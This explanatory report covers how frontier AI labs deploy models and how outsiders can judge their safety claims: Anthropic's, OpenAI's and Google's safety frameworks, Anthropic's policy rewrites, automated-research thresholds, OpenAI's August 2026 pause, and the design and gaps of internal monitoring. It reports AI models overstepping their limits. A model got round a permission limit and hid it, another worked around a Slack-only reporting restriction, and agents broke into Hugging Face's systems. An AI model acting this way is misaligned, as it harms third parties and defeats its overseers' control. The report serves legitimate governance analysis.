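# Deploying Frontier AI Models Safely: What Labs Do, What They Say About the Risks, and How Outsiders Can Judge Them

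## What a frontier release involves, and why outsiders cannot check it

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. The same model can write software, summarise a medical paper, search the web and carry out a long task on a computer with little supervision. Few companies can build one. Training a leading model from scratch costs hundreds of millions of US dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an evidence survey that governments launched at a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England. The best-known developers are Anthropic, which makes Claude; OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; and Google, which makes Gemini.

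Frontier AI developers warn that their own models could contribute to catastrophes. They also publish arguments that their tests and safeguards (such as filters, access rules and monitoring) keep the danger low. Both how a company reaches that conclusion and why outsiders should accept it depend on what happens between the start of training and the model's release to customers.

### From training to release

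Training has two main parts. In pre-training, developers feed the model an enormous amount of text, images and other data, and an algorithm adjusts its weights, the numbers that set how strongly each part of the network affects the others. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training then makes the model usable. People or automated checks score its answers, and further training favours the kinds of answer that score well. Developers save snapshots along the way, so at this stage "the model" is a family of versions. Anthropic's includes a "helpful-only" version without safeguards, which lets testers see what the model could do if its protections failed.

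The next stage is internal deployment, in which the company's own staff use the model, often to write code and do research. External deployment gives other people access to the model through an app, through a programming interface that lets other firms' software send it requests, or as weights that anyone can download. Customers seldom use the model on its own. Bengio and colleagues explain that GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and content filters.

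Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview went through these stages in 2026. The dates come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). A system card is the document a company publishes with a model to report its tests, safeguards and known faults. Early signs in training suggested that the model would be unusually strong. For the first time, Anthropic delayed wide internal use for a 24-hour review, to gain some assurance that the model would not damage the company's own computer systems. Staff received an early version on 24 February. Tests then showed that the model could find and exploit previously unreported flaws in major operating systems and web browsers on its own. On 7 April Anthropic announced a limited release, for defensive security work only, to partners including Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and Cisco, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Limits Mythos Model Release in Bid to Stave Off Hacks*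 (2026). Staff had been using versions of the model for six weeks by then.

Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes how the company then widened access, first to about 150 more organisations in over fifteen countries and then by offering a successor, Mythos 5, to vetted partners. To sell similar abilities to the general public, Anthropic created Claude Fable, a parallel line with safeguards that block or limit the model's work in risky areas. The current versions, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, are the same underlying model with different protections.

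A lab can also withdraw a model after releasing it. On 12 June 2026 Anthropic switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all customers, after the US government ordered it to suspend access by foreign nationals. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the order as an escalation in the use of export controls. The government lifted the restrictions about three weeks later (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Anthropic could switch the models off because it runs them on computers it controls, whereas nobody can recall weights that people have already downloaded.

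### The harms companies guard against

Four dangers come up again and again in the companies' safety documents.

Biological and chemical weapons are one concern. Someone with an undergraduate science degree might be able to produce a known pathogen with a model's help but not without it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company's safety framework for dangerous capabilities, distinguishes this from a second case, in which a well-funded team uses a model to design a new weapon without recruiting one of the few hundred specialists who could do it now. Bengio and colleagues note that in 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out real help to novices.

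Cyberattack is another. A criminal could ask a model to find an unknown flaw in a hospital's software and write the program that exploits it. A defender would ask for much the same work to repair the flaw, so this ability is awkward to restrict.

A model can behave in misaligned ways even when nobody is trying to misuse it. While working on an ordinary task, it might run into a limit on its permissions, find a way round it and then hide what it did. Anthropic reports a cover-up of this sort in the Mythos Preview card, among cases it describes as rare.

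The last danger is AI-accelerated research. Models could take over so much of the work of building their successors that progress that used to take two years would take one. Although this would not injure anyone directly, the other dangers might then arrive faster than anyone could test for them or build protections against them.

The table of capability thresholds in Anthropic's policy has no separate row for cyberattacks, and Anthropic says the policy did not require it to withhold Mythos Preview from general sale. Someone who had read only the published policy would not have predicted that Anthropic would restrict the model.

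Misuse is harm done by a person who uses a model as a tool. Misalignment is a model pursuing ends, or using means, that its developers and users did not intend. The two require different defences. A company can counter misuse by vetting its customers, filtering their requests and closing accounts, but these measures don't help when the customer is honest and the model is at fault. Misalignment can also do damage before release, while the model is at work inside the company with access to code and to the training of later models. The same skill can contribute to both risks. Anthropic judged Mythos Preview its best-aligned model so far by nearly every measure it had, yet warned that the model's rare lapses could be very concerning because it was so capable, particularly at hacking.

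AI-accelerated research fits neither term neatly. It could happen with every user well-meaning and every model obedient.

### Who takes part

Inside the company, specialist staff run the tests and write up the risks. At Anthropic, other employees then criticise the draft of each risk report, a periodic document on the danger from all the company's models together. The chief executive and a designated safety official, the Responsible Scaling Officer, decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to do about deployment. They pass their decision on to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body whose powers include approving the choice of outside reviewers. The board and the trust must explicitly approve the decision only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on marginal risk, the argument that other companies' models already pose much of the same danger. The chief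 executive, who is also responsible for the company's commercial success, therefore usually shares the final decision on whether its safety argument is good enough.

Outside evaluators test models at the lab's invitation. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to several external groups, including government organisations, to test for risks from hacking, weapons, manipulation and loss of control. The two government institutes that matter most in this field are Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The American government became more involved during 2026. In June the president ordered a voluntary scheme for examining frontier models before public release, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). Officials also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

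Users help test a model, whether they mean to or not. They put it to uses that no tester thought of, and some look for ways past its safeguards. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which putting a harmful request into the past tense got round a model's safety training. Some companies pay people who report such weaknesses.

### The checking problem

The company has every version of the model, the full test results, logs of what the model did during training and internal use, and records of who decided what. Outsiders get only a product and a document. This makes the developer both the creator of the technology and its main assessor, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes.

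Outsiders can learn only part of what they need to know by testing the released product. Anthropic tested whether Mythos Preview could help people plan a biological attack by using an earlier snapshot with the safeguards removed, and relied on automated tests to argue that this snapshot was about as capable as the released model. Customers cannot repeat that comparison because they have neither the snapshot nor a version of the released model without safeguards. They also cannot afford to build an equivalent model to study, as the cost of leading models has grown about 3.5-fold each year since 2020. Labs never release some of their most capable systems to the public, and release others only after months of internal use.

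Companies have decent reasons for some of this secrecy. A full account of how a model helped with a dangerous experiment could help someone carry it out. Rivals could use details of a model's training, and thieves could use details of its security. Anthropic has committed to marking every redaction (material removed from the public version) in its risk reports and to trying to give a brief reason. But readers still cannot judge whether the missing material would have changed the conclusion.

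Even a government's findings may reach the public through the company. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Redeploys Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5 After US Lifts Export Curbs* relayed Anthropic's announcement, made when Fable 5 returned in July 2026, that researchers from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation had tested the model's safeguards and found them "extraordinarily strong". This is better evidence than the company's opinion alone, but it would be stronger if the announcement had included the tests.

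People who ask whether they can trust a release may be asking any of three questions, and evidence that helps answer one is often little help in answering another.

Whether a model is safe is partly a scientific question, and the company may not know the answer. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap", in which results from tests before release do not reliably predict what a model does in the world. They add that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. Anthropic concluded that catastrophic risk from Mythos Preview was low, but conceded that it had to rely on noisy trends and its own staff's impressions because the model had reached the top of many of the objectively scored tests. Even an outsider with access to all the company's files would face the same uncertainty.

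Whether a company did what it said is usually a matter of fact that an inspector with access could establish. Around the Bletchley summit in 2023, four major developers agreed to let the British institute test models before deployment. By late April 2024, three of them had yet to provide access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. That lapse came to light because another party was waiting for the access. When a promise concerns only internal work, the public mostly depends on the company to admit that it fell short. In the public log of changes to its policy, Anthropic (2026) admits that in the policy's first year it finished one round of tests three days late and, in other rounds, omitted some basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. The second fault is more serious, because tests without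 those techniques can make a model look weaker than it is.

*Is the company telling all it knows?* This is probably the hardest question to settle from outside, because outsiders cannot inspect what the company leaves out. Anthropic promises to publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds than those it has already analysed in public. The 30 days start only when Anthropic itself makes that determination. It also promises to show unredacted risk reports to at least 200 employees and to let staff report breaches anonymously, which makes a serious omission more likely to come out if somebody is willing to speak.

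A company can keep every promise in a weak policy, or be frank about a dangerous model. In the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic disclosed that late in testing it had found oversights that put it at risk of underestimating what its models could do. This disclosure is evidence of the company's candour, but also a reason to have less confidence in its tests.

### From promises to auditors, 2023 to 2026

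Public commitments of this kind began in earnest on 21 July 2023, when seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made voluntary promises at the White House. *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), held in the AGORA policy archive, committed them to test their systems before release, partly through independent experts, and to protect unreleased weights from theft. They also promised to share information about risks with one another and with governments, make it easier for outsiders to report flaws, develop ways of marking AI-generated content, and report publicly what their systems could and could not do. Tech Monitor reported at the time that the promises applied mainly to future, more powerful models and left out those already on sale, such as GPT-4 and Claude 2. Eight more companies joined that September, as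 the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) records, and Apple later became the sixteenth.

The sixteen companies' promises were not legally binding. After the November 2024 presidential election, the news site FedScoop asked all sixteen whether they would stand by them. According to its article *Where Biden’s voluntary AI commitments go from here*, Inflection and Scale AI said they would, Nvidia said its position had not changed, and Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment. The article also cites an earlier review by MIT Technology Review, which found progress on adversarial testing and security, but more work to do on public reporting of capabilities and on channels for outsiders to report problems, which were the promises that would have told outsiders most.

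Meanwhile, companies had begun writing their own rules. Anthropic published the first safety framework in September 2023, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies from several continents promised to publish their own frameworks. They also promised to name the thresholds at which risks would become intolerable and, in extreme cases, "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all", according to AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). In 2025, twelve companies published or updated such frameworks.

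Anthropic then rewrote its policy in February 2026 and committed to regular risk reports, now due every three to six months. GovAI welcomed the added transparency but pointed out that the reports still rely largely on the company's own claims. On 29 September, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI), a voluntary agreement described in Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Under the accord, they have until 31 December 2026 to hire outside auditors, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

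## Writing the rules in advance: company safety frameworks

In a safety framework, a company sets out which capabilities it treats as dangerous and what it will do when a model has them. It writes these rules before the model exists, when no launch date depends on them.

Holden Karnofsky developed the idea in 2023 with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and later joined Anthropic to work on its version. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Karnofsky explains that the plan relied largely on companies wanting to avoid embarrassment. He hoped that a company that had publicly linked a protection to safe development would hurry to put it in place rather than fall short in public. He also hoped that lawmakers would adopt practices companies had already tried, and that the thresholds would help people agree about how dangerous models were. A voluntary halt to AI development was not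 a core goal, though many people thought it was.

### From a danger to a decision

A company begins by choosing which dangers to plan for. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers severe harm, which it defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. OpenAI tracks a capability closely only if it meets five conditions. The capability must be measurable and have a believable path to causing harm. The harm must be severe, and it must either strike at once or be impossible to remedy. It must also be new, meaning that nobody could have caused it in the same way with the tools of 2021. Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattack and AI self-improvement meet all five conditions. Nuclear weapons do not, so OpenAI lists them among the dangers it is still studying and sets no threshold.

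The next step is to describe the ability that would call for stronger protections. OpenAI uses two capability thresholds for each danger, High and Critical. A model reaches High for biology if it gives someone with basic technical training meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical threat, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered. It reaches Critical if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can carry out the whole engineering process without a person once connected to laboratory equipment.

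The company then ties protections to each level. At High, OpenAI must have safeguards against misuse before releasing a model and suitable security while developing it. At Critical, it also needs safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release. In April 2025, OpenAI had not yet worked out what would be enough at the Critical level, and it promised to halt further development until it had.

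At OpenAI, a group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, top management accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the result. As at Anthropic, the people responsible for revenue also decide whether the safeguards are good enough.

A framework can go wrong at any of these steps. The company may leave out the danger that turns up first, describe an ability so loosely that nobody can tell whether a model has it, or promise a protection it cannot build. Anthropic's policy has had all three problems.

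### How the leading frameworks differ

Google published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024, eight months after Anthropic's first policy. The three companies' frameworks follow the same steps but differ in the details.

| | Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) | Google, version 3 (September 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangers with thresholds | Chemical and biological weapons; misaligned systems in high-stakes settings; automated research | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattack; AI self-improvement | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattack; harmful manipulation; automated AI research; misalignment |
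| Form of the thresholds | A description of an ability, or of how people use the model | Two levels, High and Critical | "Critical capability levels" |
| What a crossing brings | Measures Anthropic plans for itself, beside stricter ones it recommends to the industry | Safeguards before release at High, and during development at Critical | Tighter security, and a safety case before release |
| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Management, on the Safety Advisory Group's advice | Internal governance councils |

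The dangers a company chooses to cover can affect how it must handle a model. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability, although the company's policy had no threshold for hacking. Under OpenAI's rules, a model reaches Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems without human help. OpenAI would at least have had to ask whether those rules required it to halt development of a model with Mythos Preview's record against operating systems and browsers. The companies also differ on manipulation. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a severe danger in April 2025, and Google added a threshold for harmful manipulation five months later.

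The frameworks also differ in how much they specify. Anthropic's early policies grouped protections into numbered AI Safety Levels (ASLs), each with a list of required controls. Anthropic now finds such lists too rigid for future models and recommends instead that a developer make "a strong argument" that the danger is contained. Google takes a similar approach with its safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence that a system is safe enough for a stated use. An argument can take account of attacks and defences that nobody foresaw when the company wrote its policy. But a list is easier to check, because an inspector can see whether a control is in place, while someone has to judge whether an argument is sound. Anthropic concedes that developers may have very different views of good risk assessment, and thinks the best judge would be a third party with authority over all the frontier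 developers.

In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues at the French non-profit SaferAI scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria based on risk management in safety-critical industries. The criteria cover how companies identify risks, analyse and evaluate them, treat them, and govern the whole process. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 per cent. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would still have scored only 52 per cent.

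Nearly all the frameworks had the same weaknesses. Companies generally did not quantify the risk they would tolerate, name the abilities at which they would pause development, or search systematically for dangers that nobody had yet thought of. Staff can use a capability threshold to decide when to add protections, but not to decide how small a chance of mass casualties is small enough. The scores apply only to documents, and a company with a thin framework might still behave carefully. They also predate Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of its policy, which loosened the best-known promise in any of these frameworks.

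### One promise, from 2023 to 2026

Anthropic's 2023 policy committed the company not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. The second version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed a release only if the model's abilities were well short of the next threshold, or if the company had put the required safeguards in place and checked that the model did not need still stronger ones.

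Smaller promises changed first. In 2023 Anthropic said it would define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. It had not fully done so when it released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 protections in May 2025, as Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported at the time. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated. The company later added that it had set thresholds for ASL-4, but the original promise had also covered tests to warn that a model was getting close to them. Anthropic lists the change to this promise in its changelog under March 2025 and says that tying each new level to the one before had added needless complexity. According to Obsolete, the main version history on the company's website did not explicitly note the change, though a marked-up copy of the policy linked from the same page did.

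Also in May 2025, Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. It reasoned that a biological attack was more likely to come through users who got round a model's safeguards than through an employee who stole its weights. This may well be right, but the company relaxed the standard in the month it first had to meet it, and a reader who saw only the announcement that ASL-3 was in force would not have known about the change.

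*Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) substantially changed Anthropic's framework. It separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry would have to do to keep catastrophic risk low. Anthropic says it cannot commit to taking the industry-wide measures on its own. It expects to meet both sets of measures for known chemical and biological weapons, but gives no such assurance for new ones. At the threshold for automated research, the industry-wide measures would probably require security that could withstand the strongest state-backed attackers and controls that even the chief executive could not bypass. For its own part, Anthropic promises ambitious security research, better records and more testing.

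The case for the split is a collective-action argument. Catastrophic risk depends on what every developer does. If the most careful company stops to build better protections while the others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, the careful company loses its ability to do safety research on the strongest models, and the world may be less safe than if it had continued. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen but thought it likely enough to prepare for. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense when competitors were "blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

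Anthropic had other reasons too. It had expected that crossing a threshold would provide clear evidence of danger that it could take to governments and other companies. Instead, its models entered what it calls a "zone of ambiguity". They passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial that Anthropic supported was also ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. The strictest protections also looked out of reach for one company. The research institute RAND had judged that security able to stop the most capable states was not currently possible and would probably need help from national security agencies.

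Critics objected that people had relied on the promise. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, credited the company for announcing the change before it would have had to break its word. He still held that it had broken promises and made future trust harder, both between labs and between labs and governments. A commenter on Karnofsky's post wrote that Anthropic employees had told them on more than a dozen occasions that the policy bound the company, and had dismissed warnings that the company would never meet its own future security standards. This is one person's recollection, but the warnings about the standards proved correct.

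Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, replies that Anthropic had always kept the right to revise the policy, and that the original 2023 proposal for such policies included an escape clause for a company whose rivals pressed ahead. He accepts that people could easily get the impression that the policy was a binding promise, and that Anthropic was responsible for that. But he doesn't regret the change, because he thinks the old rules had begun to do harm. Staff could see no way to build the next level of security in time without pausing development, perhaps for years, so that goal no longer motivated useful work the way the achievable ASL-3 goal had.

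The old rules also put pressure on risk assessment. If Anthropic declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, its policy would force it to slow down or stop, at enormous cost and, in Karnofsky's view, with little benefit to the public. He says he felt heavy pressure to find that models fell short of the thresholds, though he does not think the company made unreasonable calls. His account is believable partly because the admission is awkward for Anthropic. Any company that decides for itself whether it has triggered a costly rule has a reason to decide that it has not.

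Karnofsky makes a good case that the new policy is more workable, but he does less to answer the complaint about reliance. A clause allowing Anthropic to change its mind did not help people who took jobs there, or defended the company, because they believed it would stop. Whether a lone pause would do any good is a separate disagreement. Karnofsky expects that pausing today would make Anthropic look alarmist and encourage its competitors. He can imagine circumstances in which it would be right, but he does not think anyone can specify them well enough to commit to a pause in advance.

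Anthropic has replaced its old requirements with a published Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals on which it grades itself. In February 2026 it set a goal of finding ways around its own biological and chemical weapons filters at least as well as all the outsiders it pays to look for them, with a deadline of 1 January 2027. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that it finished in October, almost three months early. This is some evidence that a company can meet a goal even without a penalty for missing it, though Anthropic both chose the goal and judged the result. Mowshowitz describes the new policy as a plan of action rather than a set of commitments, and advises readers to plan accordingly.

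### What the companies promise about rivals

Anthropic kept some promises that depend on its competitors. If it has clear evidence that it is well ahead in building a "highly capable" model (one that crosses the automated-research threshold), it will delay development as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will match their protections or wait until it can. If just one competitor adopts a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to catch up but will not necessarily delay anything.

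These promises are weaker than they look. A single fast rival is enough to release Anthropic from the commitment that applies when it leads, and a single careless one releases it from the commitment to match the others. Anthropic also expects that it often won't have enough information to tell whether a condition holds. Karnofsky describes the clauses as signals of intention and thinks neither their benefits nor their drawbacks are large.

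In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause that lets it lower its own requirements for a type of danger if another developer releases a model with High or Critical abilities in that area and no comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its protections stronger than the other developer's. The last condition sets a minimum for OpenAI's safeguards, but that minimum depends on how strong the other developer's protections are.

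Google's February 2025 framework similarly warned that its adoption of some measures might depend on whether others adopted them too. So by the time Anthropic rewrote its policy, neither of its main competitors was promising to keep its safeguards regardless of what others did. Anthropic's change was therefore less of a departure from industry practice than the headlines suggested. A company that wanted to be strict also had less reason to expect the others to follow.

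### The threshold for automated research

Anthropic has had particular trouble defining the point at which AI research becomes dangerously automated. It introduced a threshold in October 2024 and divided it into two levels in March 2025, one for models that could fully automate the work of a junior researcher and one for models that could dramatically accelerate AI progress. In February 2026 Anthropic still ruled out the lower level for its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, but said that doing so was becoming harder and required more subjective judgements than it would like.

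The February 2026 rewrite replaced both levels with a single test of whether a model could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year. Readers pointed out that the wording could refer to either the models' progress or the researchers' productivity. In April Anthropic clarified that it meant the models' progress.

In a footnote, Anthropic gives the example of a developer that, in a normal year, trains with 3 times as much computing power as before and makes its algorithms 3 times as efficient. The combined gain, which Anthropic calls the effective scaleup, is 3 × 3 = 9. Yearly gains multiply, so a company that fits two such years of progress into one has an effective scaleup of 9 × 9 = 81 for that year.

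This is a demanding standard. If computing power still grows only threefold, algorithms must become 27 times as efficient to meet it, which is three normal years of algorithmic progress in one. Doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily be enough, since doubling the input need not double the rate of progress.

In July Anthropic revised the threshold again. Staff had asked whether it would be crossed if AI tools were doing a great deal of the research but overall progress stayed steady because other sources of progress were declining. Anthropic decided it would not, since the threshold is meant to mark the start of a self-reinforcing process. A company could therefore depend heavily on its models to maintain its normal pace without crossing the threshold on this measure.

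Under the current wording, Anthropic can cross the threshold in two ways. Its models might become able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which it defines as within a factor of five. Or it might "observe or expect" progress at twice both the pace it would expect without much help from AI and the fastest pace it sustained without such help over at least three generations of models. The second way also requires that automation plausibly explain a substantial part of the doubling and that the trend seem likely to lead to still faster progress.

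OpenAI sets its threshold much higher. It rates a model Critical for self-improvement if the model is a superhuman research scientist, or if it lets the company produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and sustain that pace for several months. OpenAI would then have to halt development until it had defined adequate safeguards. The two companies could therefore be progressing at the same speed, with one over its threshold and the other far below its own.

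In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic estimated that progress had accelerated by less than a factor of two. METR had access to a private version of the report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models in use on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the private figures implied a factor of 1.97 by METR's calculation, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not crossed the threshold. The estimates are too rough to distinguish reliably between 1.97 and 2.

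On 2 November, Anthropic disclosed in the amended prospectus for its upcoming public share sale that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Three days later, METR published its own measurement, which put recent improvement at around twice the earlier rate. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in that study, concluded in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

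On 9 November, Anthropic said in the system card for Mythos 5.2 that the model did not meet the threshold, but called this assessment uncertain. The next day it told investors that the company had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed from current models. The two statements are compatible because the first is about a single model and the second is about where the company's research is heading.

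Companies have good reason to act on expectation, because by the time a new model's test scores show that progress has sped up, the research behind them is months old. Anthropic admitted in its November filings that it had previously failed to notice an acceleration until afterwards. But outsiders can't check a forecast they haven't seen. Zinner notes that Anthropic did not say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when, and that two days later he could find no separate announcement on its news or policy pages.

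Some people doubt that AI automation caused the speed-up. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, by an OpenAI employee writing in a personal capacity, reports the objection that Anthropic's spending on computing power has been growing even faster than its models' abilities, so extra computing power may explain most of the speed-up instead. This is a fair challenge to METR's measurement but a weaker one to Anthropic's declaration, because the policy requires only that the company find it plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the speed-up.

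Crossing the threshold did not require Anthropic to stop. Under its own plan, it must keep central logs of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for security threats and suspicious behaviour by people or models. It must also pursue its security research and systematically examine its models' alignment. If it removes important material from a risk report on such models, it must obtain an outside review of that report. Karnofsky wrote in February that, under the previous policy, declaring that a model had crossed the top research threshold would have required a unilateral pause or slowdown. The wording has changed since then, so the comparison is not exact, but Anthropic probably removed that requirement about nine months before it would have applied.

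Karnofsky had predicted that the company would find it easier to be honest about such a finding once the penalty for it was lighter. The November declaration fits his prediction, but it fits the critics' fears just as well, because Anthropic announced that it had reached one of the most serious thresholds in its policy, yet it remained free to continue.

Anthropic chose to slow down a little. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still called a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable, but argued that developers now had to go slowly enough to stay safe. Anthropic delayed the first stage of training its next model from November to January, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*, and promised a longer delay if its safety work was not far enough along by then. It also adopted a waiting period before it uses any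 new frontier model to improve the next. Amodei recommended 60 to 90 days, but Anthropic set its own period at 14 days and said it might lengthen it.

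## Keeping models safe during training and internal use

Manufacturers test most products just before sale because the main danger is to the customer. METR argues that this timing suits AI poorly, since a company can endanger the public merely by possessing a powerful model or using it in-house. Before a pre-release test takes place, someone could steal the weights, an employee could secretly misuse the model, or the model could misbehave while working on the company's own systems.

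Models already act on computers during training. In reinforcement learning (RL), a form of post-training, a model attempts a task many times, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. If the task is to write software or attack a practice target, the model has to run code and use tools. Developers therefore put it in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep its actions from affecting other systems.

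Staff then give the finished model wider access. OpenAI's employees can let a model use the internet, Slack, and the company's code and internal infrastructure, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report. IT Brief New Zealand reports that when OpenAI tried this with one unreleased model, staff told it to report an experiment's results only in Slack, but it followed a benchmark's public instructions and submitted them openly. Earlier models had tended to stop when they met a restriction, but this one kept trying to get around it. OpenAI withdrew the model, added tests based on the incidents, rebuilt parts of its monitoring and brought the model back with tighter limits. An OpenAI employee thought it a good sign that the company had withdrawn a popular tool even though this slowed its own progress. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, agreed, but was troubled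 that such a step counted as good news.

Theft is the hardest of these risks to eliminate. A company can end the risks from public or internal use by switching the model off, but METR points out that the weights can be stolen for as long as the company keeps them.

### OpenAI's pause in August 2026

In July 2026, during an internal cybersecurity test, agents running on OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On the night of 6 August, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that a different model, Astra, had reached the Critical level for cyberattack, and it announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). One way for a model to reach that level is to devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay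 spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) called the slowdown that followed perhaps the first public case of a frontier lab holding back a model specifically over cyber concerns.

*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, is OpenAI's main account of its pauses. Immediately after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters on any job that could execute code or reach the internet through tools. It restored more limited code execution fairly quickly, then reviewed the jobs one by one. It also paused RL for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, while staff strengthened the training environments and attacked them to find weaknesses. Its largest planned RL run and many jobs involving Astra were still on hold on 18 August. Smaller runs continued, partly to gather evidence about how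 the models behaved.

OpenAI now requires stronger sandboxes for any job that runs model-written code. It also separates risky jobs from the internet, and says it designed the separation so that no single compromised job or service would be enough to let a model out. The strictest rules apply to Astra and all cyber-related work. OpenAI moved safety and alignment research to the new environments first, which makes sense because stopping that research during the pause would have delayed the evidence needed to end the pause.

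In August, OpenAI took a narrower step than the halt it had promised in 2025 for Critical models. It wrote stricter requirements, stopped the Astra work that did not yet meet them, and let the rest continue. Whether OpenAI kept its promise depends on whether "cannot rule out" counts as reaching the Critical threshold, and on whether the August requirements amount to the safeguards it had not yet defined in 2025. OpenAI named the kinds of control it was adding, such as restricted network access and encryption of the weights, but did not say how strong an attack they should withstand.

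### What monitoring covers and what it costs

Before July, OpenAI concentrated its monitoring on internal use of frontier models and frontier RL runs, which it considered its riskiest work. Nobody was monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI had underestimated what that model could do, according to chief scientist Jakub Pachocki in The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. The breach is a strong argument against monitoring only the most dangerous work, because a company has to know in advance which work that is.

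OpenAI now monitors all reinforcement learning and testing that involves tools for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor. Since 7 August it has also monitored every other use of Astra with tools. Detectors first inspect the model's internal activity for every token (a word or piece of a word) it produces. They pass suspicious cases to slower, more expensive automated investigators, which examine the model's actions, its available reasoning and the whole course of the task.

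OpenAI's 30-minute target for alerts starts when its system flags the activity, which may be some time after the activity began. If the model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, the alert goes to the safety, security and research teams. They have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm, and OpenAI expects them to pause the work if they cannot. Even if everyone meets these targets, the model could continue for up to an hour after the first flag.

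OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses roughly 20 per cent as much compute as the inference being monitored. Inference means running a model to produce output, and RL needs a great deal of it because the model has to produce every attempt that a grader scores. Monitoring's share of a company's total computing is smaller than 20 per cent, although The Next Web described it as a fifth of the machine. If a lab spent half its computing power on monitored inference, monitoring would add a tenth of the total (0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1). That is still a lot of computing power to take from research or paying customers, and a company in a close race will be tempted to cut back on monitoring.

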